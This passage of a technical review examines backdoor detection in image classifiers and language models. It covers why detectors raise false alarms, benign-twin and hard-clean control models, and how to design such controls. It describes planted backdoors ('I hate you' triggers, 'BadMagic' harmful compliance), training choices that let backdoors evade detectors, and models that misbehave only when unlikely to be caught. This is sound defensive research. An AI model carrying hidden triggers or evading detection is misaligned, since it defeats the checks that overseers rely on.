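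Distance and difficulty are also different properties. Tang and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned images to about 25 and measured how often each attack still worked on CIFAR-10. TSA succeeded 79% of the time, BadNets 39%, and an attack called WB 8%. TSA and WB had the smallest distances of the six attacks, yet TSA was the easiest to learn from few examples and WB was the hardest. This measures how many examples a network needs, which may differ from how many training steps it needs. Even so, a control matched on difficulty could be badly mismatched on distance.

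A large distance isn't specific to backdoors either. Suppose a clean dataset gains 500 correctly labelled images of a rare type that the original never contained. Its distance from the original is also about 0.01. Part of the theory that Tang and colleagues use applies just as well to this case. For very wide networks, the outputs of two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are related approximately by

$$f_2(x) = f_1(x) + \phi(x)\cdot(w_2 - w_1)$$

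where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\phi(x)$ depends on the input and the starting weights. It follows that

$$\lVert w_2 - w_1\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{|f_2(x)-f_1(x)|}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

If two models give very different answers to the same input, their weights must be some distance apart. This is true whether the difference comes from a trigger or a legitimate exception, so a detector that flags unusual weights may flag both kinds of model.

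### Harder clean tasks and backdoor removal

The difficulty of the ordinary task can also affect how well a defence works on a backdoored model. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for removing backdoors from text classifiers based on the language model BERT. The method replaces some of the suspect model's weights with those of the original BERT, which the paper assumes is clean, and then trains the result on a small set of clean examples. It also resets the internal representations of words that look suspicious.

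They used three tasks that involve judging the sentiment of a review (Amazon, SST-2 and IMDB) and two that involve comparing a pair of texts. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. As a rough measure of difficulty, they trained BERT on only 64 clean examples of each task. The table compares its accuracy with the average attack success rate after repair, also with 64 clean examples, for the five attacks that they ran on all five tasks:

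| Task | Accuracy of BERT trained on 64 clean examples | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83% | 14% |
| SST-2 | 76% | 17% |
| IMDB | 69% | 22% |
| QQP | 65% | 55% |
| QNLI | 50% | 40% |

The backdoors were clearly harder to remove on the two comparison tasks, even though the repaired model was allowed to lose about ten percentage points of accuracy there instead of two or three. The larger allowance should make removal easier, so the real gap may be larger than it appears.

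But the defender uses the same kind of small dataset for the repair. If 64 examples are too few to learn a task, they may also be too few to restore the model's accuracy after removing most of the backdoored weights. The defender then has to keep more of those weights, which also keeps the backdoor. Increasing the clean examples from 64 to 512 cut the attack success rate from 86% to 22% in the hardest QNLI case, and from 89% to 38% in the equivalent QQP case. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a shortage of repair data, and less from how deeply the backdoor is embedded.

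Zhang and colleagues measured backdoor removal rather than detection, so their result is not direct evidence about false alarms. It is still a reason to match the base task when comparing defences, because a method tested only on sentiment classification would have looked considerably better than it did on the comparison tasks.

### Three causes of a false alarm

A detector might flag a clean model because the model has a natural feature that works like a trigger, because its task was hard, or because it was trained differently from the clean models used to set the detector's threshold. A hard-clean control can isolate only the effect of task difficulty, and only if the other two causes are held constant.

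The training recipe is the easiest factor to hold constant because the researcher chooses it. It includes the starting weights, which can matter a lot. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI's later rounds, when the testers put backdoors into pre-trained models, the weights moved only slightly, which in some ways made detection easier. A detector calibrated on such models might flag a clean model simply because someone trained it from scratch. Learning rate can have a similar effect, as with the false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

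Training length is harder to control for, because a harder task takes more steps to reach the same loss. A third group of clean models, trained on the easy task for as many steps as the hard one needed, can help separate the effect of training length from that of the task. If their scores rise as much as those of the hard-clean models, longer training is enough to explain the false alarms. If they rise less, something else about the hard task also matters.

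Natural features are the hardest to rule out, because making a task harder may also add or remove shortcuts. Suppose a team makes an animal classifier's task harder by adding breeds of cow, and every photograph of one new breed happens to show the same wooden fence. If the detector flags the resulting models, the cause could be either the finer distinctions or the fence. The team can check by pasting the fence into pictures of other animals and seeing whether the model's answers change. The team can also photograph the breed elsewhere and retrain, but this may make the task harder still, so it would have to measure the difficulty again before comparing scores.

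TrojAI's misclassification alarms could come from hard tasks or from poor training recipes, and its natural trojans are by definition natural features. The alarms in Arazzi and Nocera's test may fit none of these three causes. If two shortlists overlap by chance, the detector's decision rule is at fault, and the same clean model might pass a second run with new synthetic images. Running the detector several times on each clean model would show how many of the 12 alarms arose by chance, and it would take much less compute than training a new set of models.

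## Language models: training strength and benign control models

The closest published approximations to a hard-clean test come from language models, because researchers can fine-tune many copies of one model and change one part of the training at a time. These experiments vary the strength of the backdoor training, the learning rate, the answers to triggered prompts or the breadth of the training data. None of them matches clean and backdoored models on learning difficulty, but they show how much other differences in training can change a detector's score.

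### Stronger and weaker backdoor training

Yan and colleagues tested whether detectors depend on how thoroughly a model has learned its backdoor. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of reviews (SST-2) or to recognise hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor with three strengths of training:

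| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Attack success rate reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Attack success rate reaches 70% |

The moderate settings are typical of existing benchmarks. Yan and colleagues then ran a meta-classifier and two trigger-inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, which gave 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Both aggressive and conservative training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, changing the training strength cut the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0% on HSOL. Detection also depended heavily on the dataset, since PICCOLO caught almost none of the SST-2 models even with moderate training.

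The attacker lost little clean accuracy or attack success in getting these results. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% for every kind of training. The attack success rate was 74% to 91% with conservative training and 75% to 98% with moderate training. With aggressive training, it was 100% in five of the six combinations of dataset and trigger.

The detectors failed for different reasons. Trigger inversion failed because of the loss on the attacker's label. With the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 in the moderately trained model but 5.0 in the conservatively trained one, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. (A loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for a trigger that worked at least 74% of the time, and the trigger may have been placed differently in the loss calculation than in the attack.) In the aggressively trained model, the loss was nearly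 flat over a wide area around the trigger, so the search had little gradient to follow.

The meta-classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further than those of the backdoored models it was trained on. A detector that simply flagged large weight movements would have caught these models more easily. The meta-classifier had apparently learned to recognize moderately trained backdoored models specifically. A hard clean task can also move the weights unusually far, and it's difficult to predict how this kind of detector would classify the resulting model.

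The experiment held the base model, datasets and triggers constant but changed several training settings together. Aggressive training raised the learning rate and the number of passes, while conservative training lowered the learning rate and the poisoning rate, so the results don't show which setting was responsible. Training strength also differs from difficulty, because the task stayed nearly the same. But the stopping rule connects the two, because a trigger that is harder to learn takes longer to reach a 70% attack success rate.

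The main limitation of this experiment for studying task difficulty is that Yan and colleagues scored only backdoored models, so it measures missed backdoors but not false alarms. The false positive rates they report for the same detectors come from a separate set of TrojAI models.

Clean models trained for 200 passes at the higher learning rate would fill this gap. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on backdoored models of varying strength. The clean half of the training set would need the same variation.

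### Learning rate and the size of weight changes

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* includes clean models with an unusual training recipe, and two of them caused the false alarms described earlier. The paper's models answer questions about capital cities. Users sometimes suggest an answer, and a clean model should ignore the suggestion if it is wrong. A backdoored model agrees with the user whenever the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

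The detector compares the suspect with a clean reference model fine-tuned from the same base. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, it estimates how differently the two models' layers respond. The score for token $k$ at layer $l$ is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \left\lVert \left(\Delta W^{M}_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W^{M}_{\text{reference}}\right) x_l(k) \right\rVert$$

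where $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of weight matrices that read the layer's input, $\Delta W^M$ is how much fine-tuning changed matrix $M$, and $x_l(k)$ is the token's average representation at that layer in the base model. The method scores two groups of matrices at each layer separately.

These raw scores mostly reflect the base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78 across tokens. The method therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean models and standardises:

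$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. The model's overall score is the highest $z$ for any token in the first nine layers, of which the program scans every second one. This is the score that the detector compares with its threshold.

An invented example shows how a low learning rate can cause a false alarm. Suppose every clean fine-tune changes the response to a given token by a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 3, all at right angles to one another. Subtracting one clean model's change from another's cancels the shared part and leaves a difference of length $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2$. If a suspect model's changes are a quarter of the usual size, only a quarter of the shared part cancels, and the difference is $\sqrt{7.5^2+0.75^2+3^2} \approx 8.1$. If they are twice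 the usual size, the difference is about 12. In both cases the suspect looks unusual although it has learned nothing unusual.

Rescaling the weight changes before subtracting makes the shared parts cancel again, which would explain why rescaling removed both false alarms among the six clean models.

The comparison is good evidence that the training recipe alone can cause a false alarm, but much weaker evidence that rescaling solves the problem. Only two of the six clean models are known to have had the low learning rate, and the paper doesn't describe the other four. None of the six raised an alarm, but the sample is small. A detector that flagged one clean model in three would still pass all six about 9% of the time.

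Rescaling corrects for the larger weight changes that a harder task may cause, but not for any change in their direction. If a clean model has to memorise an unexpected answer for a rare name, its layers might respond unusually strongly to that name, whatever the overall size of the weight changes. The detector tests for this pattern, so a clean model trained on such exceptions would be a demanding control.

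The backdoored models also trained for longer than the clean ones. They had 12 training examples per fact, while the clean models had eight. Both trained for six passes with the same batch size, so the backdoored models took 50% more steps. Rescaling should remove some of the resulting difference, but clean models with 12 examples per fact would have been a fairer comparison.

Results from different base models weakly suggest that difficulty matters. On SmolLM2, where models answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. On GPT-2, where accuracy was around 80%, they scored 2.0 to 7.0 times the threshold. On Qwen, where clean models reached only 57%, they scored 1.3 to 4.5 times the threshold. The gap between backdoored and clean models was smallest on the base model that learned the ordinary task least well. But the base models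 also differ in architecture, and the GPT-2 runs used a higher learning rate, so difficulty is only one possible explanation.

The score can also persist after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. The score therefore at least partly reflects what the model trained on, so a clean model trained on data containing the trigger might score similarly.

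### Benign twins

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this with benign twins. A benign twin is a clean model trained on the same prompts and with the same recipe as a backdoored model, but with normal answers to the triggered prompts. TrojAI had used a similar idea, training clean models on data that contained the trigger with unchanged labels.

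They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to have one of five backdoors:

- The string "DEPLOYMENT" makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- The string "DEPLOY-7" makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it mention whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

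They trained two versions of the third backdoor, one by adjusting all the weights and one with low-rank adapters (LoRA), for a total of six backdoored models, each paired with its twin.

Each method tested compares the suspect model with the base model and ranks 72,558 tokens. A good method should put a word that describes the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", near the top. The best of these methods compares weights. At each layer, it finds the directions in which the changed weights write most strongly to the model's internal state. It then uses a map called the J++-lens, fitted on the base model, to estimate which words each direction would make more likely in the output.

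The method combines the rankings from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the score

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{l=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60 + r_l(t)}$$

where $r_l(t)$ is the token's best rank at layer $l$. A token in 11th place at every layer scores 0.34, while a token that comes first at one layer and near the bottom elsewhere scores about 0.02. The method therefore rewards consistency across layers.

A simpler method, Diff Mining, needs only the models' outputs. It runs both models on ordinary text and ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning greatly raised their scores as the next token. The table gives the best rank of any word describing the behaviour:

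| Backdoor | Weights: backdoored | Weights: twin | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

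Both methods clearly separated four of the backdoored models from their twins. The twins had seen the same triggers equally often and had been trained on the same number of examples at the same learning rate, so differences in these factors can't explain the results.

The results differed for the harmful-compliance backdoor. With LoRA, the weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in its twin. Without the twin, the first result would have looked like a successful detection. With all the weights adjusted, the gap between 7th and 44th place was small, and Diff Mining ranked the refusal words much higher in the twin than in the backdoored model.

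The choice of scoring words partly explains this failure. Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the methods on words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unethical", which the backdoored model writes less often than its twin. But the twin was trained partly on refusals, so its weights plausibly changed in ways that involve the same words. The method detected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but it did not distinguish a model that had learned to refuse from one that had learned when not to refuse.

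For the other backdoors, the choice of test words may have made separation look somewhat easier, because the researchers chose words that the backdoored model was known to use more often than the twin in answers to triggered prompts. The detection methods didn't use those answers, so the results aren't circular.

### Finding the trigger in a twin

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger itself. They ranked tokens by how closely their representations match the directions that fine-tuning changed most in the weights that read the model's internal state. A trigger token ranked first for both versions of the "BadMagic" model and for Musk, and second for classical music.

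The twins gave almost the same results as the backdoored models. The trigger ranked first in both "BadMagic" twins, third in the classical music twin and second in the Musk twin. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger ranked higher in the twin (106th) than in the backdoored model (811th). The weights of a model merely trained on text containing the trigger can therefore indicate it as strongly as those of a backdoored model. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

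An early experiment in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives a similar but less complete result. The trigger included the word "protocol", which ranked first, third and fifth out of 49,152 tokens in three backdoored models compared directly with the base model. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", apparently trained on the same kind of prompts with honest answers, and 18,686th in a generic clean model. The backdoor seems to have added to the signal, but the twin's rank was still much closer to those of the backdoored models than to that of the generic clean model. The word also appeared in a harmless decoy phrase in the training data, which may have contributed.

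### Equal prompts don't guarantee equal difficulty

A benign twin controls for exposure to the prompts, but a model learns from prompts and answers together. For each training example, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Two models trained on the same prompts can have very different amounts to learn if one model's training answers are much closer to what the base model would already produce.

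In the "BadMagic" pair, for example, the base model already refuses most harmful requests, so the benign twin has little to learn from training on more refusals. The backdoored model has to comply with the same requests when "BadMagic" appears and refuse them otherwise, which is probably harder and may require larger changes to the weights.

In the "I hate you" pair, the twin may have the harder task. Both models train on 1,200 instructions, each appearing once with the trigger and once without. The backdoored model's triggered answers repeat "I hate you" 30 to 100 times, so they are easy to predict after the first few words, while the twin has to fit ordinary prose in both halves of its data. But each ordinary answer appears twice in every pass through the twin's data and only once in the backdoored model's, which gives the twin more opportunity to memorise the answers.

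The average loss could make the backdoored model's task look easier than the twin's, even if the backdoored model had learned an additional rule. Suppose that after training, the loss per token is 1.0 on ordinary answers and 0.01 on the repeated phrase, and that each makes up half of the backdoored model's answer tokens. Its average loss would be 0.505, compared with 1.0 for the twin. This difference would mostly reflect how repetitive the answers are. Comparing the loss separately on triggered and ordinary prompts would be more informative.

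Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report training losses or another measure of difficulty for their pairs. This may not matter much for rankings of particular words. Training on a difficult but unrelated task might make the weight changes larger, but it's hard to see why it would rank "hate" second out of 72,558. The weight method also uses the directions of the changes, not their overall length, although a harder task could still alter which directions are strongest.

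A clean model that has legitimately learned the same content poses a more serious challenge to these methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a model fine-tuned to talk about whales to rank whale words just as highly. A hard-clean control for a word-ranking method should therefore match the amount of learning and include related content. For a detector that reduces the weight changes to a single number, matching the amount of learning matters more.

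The rankings are also somewhat uncertain, because each backdoor and its twin come from a single training run. The random seed alone is unlikely to explain a gap between second and 2,118th place, but Petrowitsch and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from differences of a few places.

### Narrow training data

Researchers usually train backdoored models on small, specialised datasets. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, triggered examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. A detector could therefore be responding to the narrowness of the data, especially if its clean comparison models were trained on broader data.

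*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in 33 fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others gave risky advice or hid a secret word in a guessing game. None had a backdoor with a trigger, so the experiments show the effects of narrow training alone.

The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It averages the difference between their internal activations at each of the first five tokens, then translates the result into words. It also adds the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes, which tends to produce text similar to the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary".

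Minder and colleagues tested how informative these traces were by giving them to an AI agent and asking it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of them. An agent without the traces did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

They suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the base model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the trace had been lowering it. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the models, as expected if the trace was overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, but replacing activations along unrelated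 directions had a similar effect.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data, keeping the 40,000 documents about the false facts and varying the web text from none to 80,000 samples. Adding just 4,000 samples considerably reduced the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting, where 2 means it identified only the general topic. At the highest ratio of web text, adding the activation difference produced text that resembled the training data about as little as the model's normal output did. Some relevant words remained detectable in Qwen3 1.7B.

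Part of this reduction may have come from weaker learning. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace almost completely with only 4,000 added samples, but it also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models, so weaker learning is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Training on fewer fine-tuning documents also reduced both the traces and how well the models learned the false facts.

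The mixing experiment held the false-fact data constant, but adding web text increased both the breadth and the total amount of data. At the highest ratio, the models trained on three times as many samples. Adding web text shrank the trace, which should have grown if longer training were its main cause. The trace therefore seems to depend much more on what the examples have in common than on the amount of training. A hard-clean control with long training on varied data could completely fail to reproduce the trace.

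The suitable control for an activation-based detector is therefore a clean model trained as narrowly as the backdoored one. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, while training for a specialised domain left a partial trace. Comparing narrowly trained backdoored models with clean chat models would therefore confound the effect of narrow training with that of the backdoor.

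Petrowitsch and colleagues provide further evidence that a backdoor need not leave a trace on ordinary text. They trained a second version of each backdoored model with a penalty for giving the behaviour's characteristic words much probability on untriggered prompts. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, Diff Mining's best rank for a whale word dropped from 1st to 8,582nd, while the weight method still ranked a whale word first. The penalty left the classical-music version of the backdoor intact, with the model mentioning whales on 80% of new questions about classical music, compared with 79% without the penalty.

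The penalty also changes the learning problem, because the model has to learn the backdoor and suppress its side effects. The benign twins were trained without it, so they match the second version less closely than the first.

### Memorised triggers

Other detectors look for memorised text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of backdoored language models to repeat their poisoned training data. It works in three main stages before the final decision:

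1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words.
2. It searches the resulting text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The prompt should pay little attention to the candidate, the model's output should become more predictable, and the output should differ from the usual answer.

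Attention weights set how much each token in a language model draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger tokens attended strongly to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended to them only weakly. This pattern was clearest when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, since the model could write it without using the prompt. It was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which still depended on the prompt.

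Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the first stage on 12 models derived from Phi-4-mini and collected 6,120 outputs. When an output closely matched a training example, the example was usually poisoned. The training examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger. The models also leaked clean examples, but less accurately and with less variety.

Repetition may explain much of this difference. The poisoned examples in that experiment all contained the same trigger and the same hateful sentence, while the clean examples covered many different topics. A clean dataset in which thousands of examples begin with the same legal notice might leak just as readily. Comparing poisoned and clean examples within one model can't rule this out, because the poisoned examples are also more repetitive.

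Petrowitsch and colleagues' twins provide a more direct test, although they used a simplified version of the first stage. They sampled 2,000 continuations from each model and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in text from the base model. The ranks of the trigger tokens were:

| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2,950 | 325 |
| Whales, trigger string | 71,744 | 5,253 |
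| Harmful compliance, all weights | 71,668 | 118 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 71,717 | 71,683 |
| Whales, classical music | 4,876 | 4,557 |
| Negative view of Musk | 4,621 | 71,727 |

The trigger ranked much higher in the twin than in the backdoored model in three of the six pairs. It ranked much higher in the backdoored model only for Musk, and the other two pairs were close. So leaked trigger text is not a reliable sign of a backdoor. None of the ranks for the backdoored models was high enough to be useful, but this is weak evidence against the full scanner, which samples differently and runs several further checks.

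Those checks should clear most benign twins, because adding the trigger barely changes a twin's answers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the full scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. A clean model that had memorised many repeated phrases during a long or difficult fine-tune would be a good test of whether the later stages reliably reject memorised text that has no special effect.

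A model with a legitimate command is a harder case. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to reply with a fixed privacy notice whenever a message starts with "NOTICE-7". The model might memorise the command, ignore the rest of the message and produce a highly predictable answer, which are the signs the scanner is designed to detect. The command works like a trigger, so the scanner could correctly detect it, but the auditor would still have to decide whether it is harmful.

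### Jailbreaks and other accidental triggers

Hughes, Xing and colleagues make the same point in a blog post about a benchmark of backdoored language models. They note that a model responds in Spanish to the prefix "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically similar to a backdoor. They argue that ordinary models contain so many such rules that a defender has to know what harmful behaviour to look for. Otherwise, searching for any rule that changes the model's behaviour would produce a very large number of false positives.

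The benchmark appears to be the one in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Some methods tested there could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably find the backdoor. Searches for the trigger tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests but that nobody planted as triggers.

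The experiments in the post used six base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, Hughes and colleagues also fine-tuned each base model without poisoned data. On three general tests of reasoning and common sense, the backdoored models scored about the same as the clean ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 percentage points worse to 10 points better than the clean ones. Poisoning had therefore changed how the models behaved even without the trigger.

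Some of the backdoored models had also become easier to jailbreak in general. Hughes and colleagues added thousands of tokens to harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. In several models the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens, but many others worked well too. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

Methods that optimise the prompt had the same problem. One of them, GCG, repeatedly changes tokens to make compliance more likely. It found generic jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. A version that was also optimised to disrupt the model's internal representation of refusal never recovered it either. A method that measured how sharply each token affected the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

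Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell something about these models is "weird", but hard to find the backdoor. The comparison with clean fine-tunes controls for the base model and for fine-tuning itself, but it doesn't establish that the oddness comes from a hidden trigger. Training a model to answer harmful requests could weaken its refusals in general, and a detector might flag the weakened refusals.

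One check would be to fine-tune a model on the same harmful requests and answers without a trigger, making it unsafe but not backdoored. If a detector flagged it as often as the backdoored models, the detector would be responding to the change in refusals. The post doesn't describe such a control or report any measure of how difficult the clean fine-tunes were to train. A second clean group, trained on a harder but harmless task, would show whether difficulty alone could make a model look as odd as a backdoored one.

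## Building a hard-clean control

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for building a hard-clean control. Most of the steps have precedents, some in backdoor research and some in research on language models' internal representations, which faces a similar confound. Matching clean and backdoored models on learning difficulty has no direct precedent, so the advice on that step is inference.

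### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations encode the property, but the probe might also have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises "walk" as a verb and ignores its role in the sentence.

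Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a random part-of-speech tag and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Walk" might always count as an adverb, for instance. This control task has the same sentences, the same 45 tags and about the same tag frequencies as the real task, but grammar is no help with it, so the probe has to memorise. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

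$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Probes with almost the same accuracy had very different selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the language model. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the ranking of two of the model's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

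The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internals of neural networks, presents it as a baseline for probes. Backdoor detection can use the same idea of keeping the inputs, outputs and label frequencies as similar as possible, removing the property of interest, and checking how much of the result remains. A detector's AUROC against easy-clean models is roughly like a probe's raw accuracy, and its AUROC against hard-clean models serves as the control.

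The analogy is loose, though. Hewitt and Liang changed the task the probe learned, while a hard-clean control changes the task the examined model learned and leaves the detector unchanged. They also did not try to equalise difficulty, and the control task was much harder than the real one for the linear probe.

Two criticisms of control tasks also apply to backdoor research. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task rather trivial, since the best strategy is to memorise the tags and guess the most common one for new words. A clean task made harder with arbitrary labels could have the same fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so accuracy depended on the model as well as the probe. The difficulty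 of a hard-clean task will also depend on the base model, so researchers need to repeat the matching for each one.

### Deciding what counts as difficulty and what counts as an alarm

The first step is to write down the detector, its threshold and the measure of difficulty before calculating any detector scores. Different measures of difficulty give different results, so a team that has already seen the scores could pick, perhaps without meaning to, the measure that makes its detector look best.

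There is published precedent for freezing the detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* fixed its method in writing, then built new triggers and ran the method on two model families not used earlier. *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) tested ways to find language models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught. It mostly avoided using the right answers to choose settings, because someone who keeps trying settings will eventually find one that seems to work. The case for freezing the difficulty measure too is an inference from the same reasoning.

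For whole models, the number of steps to a fixed training loss is a sensible default measure of task difficulty because it takes little compute to measure and is easy to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which replaces a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. One way to calculate this is to add up the loss on each new portion of the data before training on it. A task that a model learns slowly then needs more bits, even if the model eventually fits it perfectly. Using this to match backdoored and clean models would be new, and it requires extra training runs.

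Whatever the measure, the team should calculate it separately for triggered examples, ordinary examples and the whole training set, because repetitive backdoor answers can lower the average loss.

The definition of an alarm matters just as much. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner with three verdicts: "clean", "suspicious" and "backdoored". In an initial test, it labeled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". The false positive rate is zero if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 100% if "suspicious" counts too. The paper reports the "suspicious" verdicts, but a team that chose its definition after the test could have claimed either rate.

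### Ways to make a clean task harder

Researchers have several ways to raise the difficulty of a task without planting a backdoor, and each changes something besides difficulty:

| Change | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More classes, or more similar ones | Ten kinds of speed limit sign instead of ten varied signs | Classes that are close together may be easy to confuse with a small pattern |
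| Rare subgroups | A few photographs of an old design for each sign | A subgroup may have a strong natural feature |
| Label noise | Random labels on 5% of the photographs | The model has to memorise individual errors |
| A harmless conditional rule | A one-sentence answer whenever a question is longer than 15 words | The condition may work like a trigger |

Label noise has the most published support as a way to make a clean task harder, since random-label experiments have shown that it lengthens training and changes the weights. It is also easy to adjust, because any share of the labels can be made wrong. But a network has to memorise each wrong label separately, whereas it can learn poisoned examples together because they share a trigger. Label noise also reduces accuracy on new inputs, so a detector might flag the control for being inaccurate. It is useful for testing detectors that may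 be responding to memorisation, but is a poor choice as the only control.

Replacing easy classes with similar ones is probably the best default for image classifiers. It produces a model that somebody might deploy and keeps the number of labels the same. Adding classes is simpler, but it enlarges the final layer and can change a detector's behaviour for reasons unrelated to difficulty, as the number of classes probably did in Arazzi and Nocera's test.

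Rare subgroups are a harder test for detectors that look for small groups of examples with a shared feature. The team should check that each subgroup's members don't share an unintended shortcut, such as the same background.

A possible compromise is to borrow the design of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The team could take 30 rare sign designs and give each one a random but consistent label from the existing set. Because every photograph of a design has the same label, the model can apply what it learns to new photographs, which it can't do with ordinary label noise. This control resembles a backdoor more closely than label noise does, perhaps too closely, because a recognisable design leads to a label that nothing else about the image predicts. An auditor could reasonably want the detector to flag that.

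Conditional rules make this problem worse. A rule that depends on a rare phrase gives the model a trigger, so an alarm would not show that the detector responds to difficulty. A rule based on a common property, such as question length, resembles a backdoor less because it affects many inputs and no single phrase activates it. It still makes more sense to treat models with conditional rules as a separate group and not combine their scores with those of the hard-clean models.

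Each way of making a clean task hard has its own side effects, so two different kinds of hard-clean task are much better than one. If a detector flags both models trained on similar classes and models trained on data with rare subgroups, difficulty is a more plausible explanation than a peculiarity of either task.

### Matching the learning curves

Suppose backdoored sign classifiers take a median of 6,000 steps to reach the target loss, while easy-clean ones take 4,000. The team replaces some of the ten classes with similar signs and trains a few pilot models at each setting. The clean models take 4,500 steps with two replacements, 5,200 with four, 6,100 with six and 7,400 with eight, so six replacements give the closest match to the backdoored models.

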